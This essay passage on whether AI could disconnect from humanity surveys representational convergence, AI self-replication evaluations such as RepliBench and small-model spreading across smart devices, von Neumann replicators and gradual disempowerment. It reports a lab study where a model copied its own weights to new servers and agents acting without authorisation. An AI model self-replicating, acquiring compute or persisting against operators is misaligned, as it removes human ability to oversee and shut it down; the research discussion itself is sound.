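If networks with different histories came to represent the world in the same way, a successor might share much of our picture of the world without inheriting it. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that capable models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. To compare two networks, take the *k* inputs that lie nearest to a given input in each, and count how many appear in both lists:

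overlap = (number of shared neighbours) / *k*

If four of the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photograph in one network are also among its ten nearest in another, the overlap is 0.4. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was, the more its neighbours for captions matched a vision model's neighbours for the corresponding pictures. But the scores rose only to about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement, and they said it was unclear how to interpret this.

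Larger networks may also score higher by chance. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers to compare. If each pair of unrelated layers had a 1% chance of looking similar, and the comparisons were independent, at least one pair would almost certainly look similar, so reporting only the best pair would show a resemblance. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling which inputs correspond to which and measuring how much similarity remained. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), measures that compare the overall arrangement of the points mostly stopped rising with model size after the correction. Agreement about which points are neighbours kept rising, but agreement about how far apart they are did not.

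The correction is itself disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying it to the best match among many layers can make the overall trend vanish, so it is unclear whether the overall arrangements converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for some convergence as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. The safest conclusion is that capable networks increasingly represent the same things as most alike.

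This agreement between networks is weaker support for continuity than it may seem, because nearly all the networks in these studies learned from text people wrote or pictures people took, and people photograph what they think is worth photographing. The networks may agree because their data describes the same world or because the data came from humans. Models that learn by acting and predicting the results could help separate these explanations, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have barely explored convergence in such models.

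Agreement about which things are alike also leaves room for many other differences. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that understanding what a model represents requires knowing how its representations work within the whole system. Davidson thought that interpreting others requires extensive agreement with them, and a shared sense of what is similar would be a start. But a shepherd and a wolf could sort animals in much the same way, even though the shepherd wants to protect the sheep and the wolf wants to eat them.

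### Why no experiment has followed a long lineage

Machines that learn from themselves are most likely to converge with humans on ideas needed to do a task well, such as the value of a queen in chess. Ideas that no task requires can persist as long as human writing stays in the training data, and they are the most likely to be lost once it is gone. Nobody has observed a lineage of machines that begins with a full human inheritance and then continues for hundreds of generations without new human data.

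None of these experiments follows human ideas through many generations of large models trained without human text. AlphaGo Zero went through more than a thousand rounds, but it had no human ideas about play to lose. Shumailov and colleagues cut their models off from human text, but the models were small and the chain was about ten generations long. R1-Zero is a single generation. Training a large model takes months and a lot of money, so training a hundred in succession is out of reach for now. Developers also have little reason to leave out human writing while it still makes their models better.

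Short experiments can't replace long ones, because very different lineages look alike at first. Two lineages could each lose 1% of their inheritance in the first generation, even if one completely protects 40% of it and the other protects nothing. After ten generations, they would differ by only about 0.3 percentage points in how much they had kept, which would be very hard to measure.

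## Whether self-modifying systems can do without people

Machines could learn from their own output for a thousand generations and still need people to replace their broken parts. Roden's test for disconnection covers this material dependence, because it is whether a system could function and replicate outside the human network. No AI system passes the test today, but researchers have started to measure some of the skills needed to pass it.

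### What a running model needs

A foundation model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a processor runs it. The most advanced processors come from a supply chain of thousands of firms. One of them, the Dutch company ASML, is the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. A model could rewrite its weights, its scaffold and its learning rule and still depend on this whole supply chain.

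Processors also use a lot of electricity. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, draws up to 700 watts. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs up to 70 megawatts for the chips alone, about as much as 58,000 average American homes use.

The chips also break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of them, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It attributed roughly 78% to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual intervention, but restarting a job on spare machines doesn't repair the broken ones. If every hardware fault had permanently disabled an eight-chip server, Meta would have lost about a sixth of its servers in that time. The real losses would be slower, because many faults clear after a reset, but without technicians the spares would eventually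 run out.

Someone has to pay for the computing a self-modifying system uses, and an AI system generally can't own property or sign a contract in its own name. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how a system might get round part of this problem by earning money from paid digital work or trading and spending it on computing, storage and other services. Once its income covered these costs, it would no longer need a sponsor. It would still need people as customers and companies to sell it computing, so it would still belong to the Wide Human.

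People also still direct the work of improving AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in its November 2026 *Technical primer* that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. This dependence on people may be the easiest to remove, because removing it takes only better software.

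### Copying without permission

AISI divides self-replication into obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. Its benchmark, RepliBench, tests simplified pieces of each, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at the later stages, copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

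AISI thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of success at each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four in only 13% of attempts. Copies could still multiply with that success rate if each one produced, on average, more than one further copy before someone shut it down. Eight attempts per copy would be just enough, so how quickly people find and remove copies matters as much as the model's skill.

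The benchmark is better at ruling replication out than at establishing it. According to AISI, a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them all might still fail to put them together. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model would try to replicate unprompted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, mentions at least one laboratory study in which a model, when it had the opportunity, copied to new servers the code and weights that researchers had presented as its own. The report concluded that agents couldn't yet operate alone for long periods, because they lost track of their progress and adapted badly to unexpected obstacles. It also said that the length of tasks they could handle had been doubling about every seven months, so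 that conclusion may not hold for long.

In October, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) made a stronger claim, that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that these tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if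 they keep improving at their historical rate.

Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* had already objected that the largest models are too big to spread like ordinary malicious software. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention, and the copies would need a lot of computing power. Zhou and Freeman avoid this objection by considering small models, which are easier to move but less capable. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, finds "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in their claim, while the computer scientist Zhengxiong Li worries about a program that improvises ways to take over devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says the likelihood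 is unknown, but neither zero nor a certainty. Her view fits the evidence best, since success in a simplified test doesn't reliably predict what happens when defenders respond.

Even if Zhou and Freeman are right, a model running on smart ovens would still depend on people. They expect the number of copies to double in a matter of days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become a million in two months, and the model would eventually run out of suitable ovens. After that, it could spread only as fast as people made new ones and plugged them in. House mice also live off people without permission, but they build their own bodies from what they eat, whereas the model couldn't build an oven or even the chip inside one.

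Several AI agents under test in 2026 acted on outside systems without authorisation, including those in AISI's *Incident Report*. It is serious when operators don't fully control an agent, but the agent still runs on hardware that they own and can switch off. To be independent, it would also have to keep running after they noticed and withdrew their support.

### Building the parts

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. The obvious difficulty is that it seems to need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this by using the description in two ways. His machine has a constructor *A*, which can build anything from a description, a copier *B*, which duplicates descriptions without reading them, and a controller *C*. If *d*(*X*) is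 the description of a machine *X*, then:

1. *C* has *A* read *d*(*X*) and build *X*.
2. *C* has *B* copy *d*(*X*).
3. *C* attaches the copy to *X* and releases them together.

When *X* is *A* + *B* + *C*, the result is another complete machine with its own description, *d*(*X*). The description covers only the machine, so there is no infinite regress. If someone adds a new device *F* to the description, the offspring will have *F* and pass it on. A self-modifying machine could therefore make its improvements heritable by writing them into *d*(*X*).

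In one version, von Neumann imagined the machine surrounded by a supply of ready-made parts. He admitted that this left out half the problem, perhaps the more important half, because it didn't explain how to make the parts from real materials.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a factory that would begin as a seed of about 100 tons on the Moon, run on solar power, and mine the lunar soil for materials to build more of itself. They called the extent to which a system can supply its own needs "closure". They thought the factory could make perhaps nine-tenths or more of its mass, and the rest, such as electronic components, would come from Earth as "vitamin parts".

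The last few per cent of closure matter more than their weight suggests. If closure is 95%, each new 100-ton factory needs 5 tons from Earth. Growing from one factory to 1,024 takes only ten doublings but requires 5,115 tons of imports. If Earth sends 50 tons a year, the Moon can gain at most ten factories a year, however many are already working, so growth is no longer exponential. If the shipments end, growth stops and the existing factories fail as their electronics wear out. This gap is especially serious for an intelligent machine, because the parts that are hardest to make are the ones it thinks with.

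Organisms have solved von Neumann's whole problem. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can build nearly everything in its cell from sugar and a few simple salts, and it doesn't need anyone to prepare them. People are less self-sufficient, since we can't make most of our vitamins or nine of the amino acids in our proteins, but other organisms make them without our help. A machine could therefore exist outside the human system without making everything itself, as long as whatever it couldn't make was available without human work, but processors don't occur in nature.

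An experiment in 2021 shows how far a living thing redesigned by people can fall short of doing without them. Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues took cells from early frog embryos and let them form balls of about 3,000 cells, which swam by beating small hairs. These were a kind of xenobot, a living machine made from frog cells. In a dish containing tens of thousands of loose frog cells, the balls pushed some of the cells into piles, and the larger piles grew into new balls that could do the same. The process lasted at most two generations, or up to four when the team used a shape rather like Pac-Man that they had found by computer search.

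The xenobots made others like themselves, much as von Neumann's machine would assemble floating parts. But the experimenters supplied the dish, the liquid and the loose cells, and they moved the offspring to a fresh dish with more cells for each new round. They hadn't changed the frogs' genes. The embryos that supplied the cells might have grown into frogs and bred without help if left in a pond, so the alteration replaced an independent way of reproducing with one that needed a laboratory.

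### An economy that no longer needs workers

A machine that tried to leave the human system would have to recreate elsewhere thousands of industries that the world economy already contains. That economy makes nearly all of its own parts, including processors, power stations and chip-printing machines, as long as people do the work. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how machines might take over this work from inside. AI would first direct human workers, and later robots would replace those workers and build more robots. The economy would stop needing people one job at a time, without machines having to rebuild it elsewhere.

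In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, the critic of successionism, and several colleagues argue that companies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. This gives people leverage, since they can strike, refuse to pay or stop listening. The leverage weakens as AI takes over these roles. Competition makes it hard for any one company or state to avoid replacing people, and changes in one area affect the others, as when automated companies use their wealth to influence governments. People may end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted in Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026).

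Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If thousands of AI systems ran the food supply and each responded only to the others, no human or machine might be able to control the supply as a whole.

Whether this is a break under Roden's thesis depends on how one reads "the Wide Human". If the Wide Human is an individual that persists through change, the automated economy would be its latest stage, even though people had become useless to it. If the Wide Human has to depend on living people, the economy would fall outside it once it could run without them, even if every factory stayed where it was. The economy would also meet Roden's other conditions, because automation is a technical alteration and an economy that maintained itself would be an agent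 in his minimal sense.

The second reading is better, since Roden cares about whether something can function without us, and this economy could. On this reading, an automated economy could be posthuman even while it fed and housed everybody, because it would contribute to the human system without depending on it. Disconnection would then involve no departure, and people might not notice when it happened. Strikes would give a rough indication of dependence, because the longer an industry keeps going without its workers, the less it needs them.

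Disconnection and disempowerment can also occur separately. Medieval lords depended completely on the labour of serfs, who had very little say in how they were governed. People could similarly lose their influence over an economy that still needed them to repair its robots, and there would be no posthumans. This is also a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, because it shows that being needed is not enough to give people power. They can reply that being needed still helps, since serfs and workers have won concessions by withholding their labour.

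Chin and colleagues mention a more sweeping objection, that we never had control and so can't lose it. Nobody steers the world economy as a whole, but control comes in degrees. People who can vote, strike and choose what to buy have more of it than people who can do none of these things, and the argument depends only on that difference.

Economists might object that, by the principle of comparative advantage, people would keep some work even if machines were better at everything, because machines would concentrate on what they did best. The principle guarantees that trade can benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. There was still work that horses could do, but most of it no longer covered the cost of their feed.

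Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people could own the machines and live on the profits, as pensioners already live on savings and taxes without anyone needing their labour. Pensioners also vote, and governments take care not to offend them. This is a good reason to doubt that losing one's economic usefulness leads directly to losing power. But that reasoning depends on courts and governments continuing to respect property and votes when they no longer need the people who have them, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

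AI might also strengthen people's position. If everyone had a capable assistant that faithfully represented their interests, they could more easily follow what governments and companies were doing and organise against it. Faithful assistants wouldn't remove the pressure of competition, since a company's owners could each tell their AI to maximise profits and get a result that none of them wanted. But people already deal with many such problems through law and treaties, and skilled AI negotiators could make these agreements easier to reach.

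States funded mainly by oil suggest what can happen when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. On average they are less democratic than other states, though political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to the oil. Norway is the best-known exception. It was a stable democracy long before it found oil in the North Sea, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. If the comparison holds, people are more likely to keep their influence over automated institutions when the laws that protect it are firmly in place before those institutions can operate without people.
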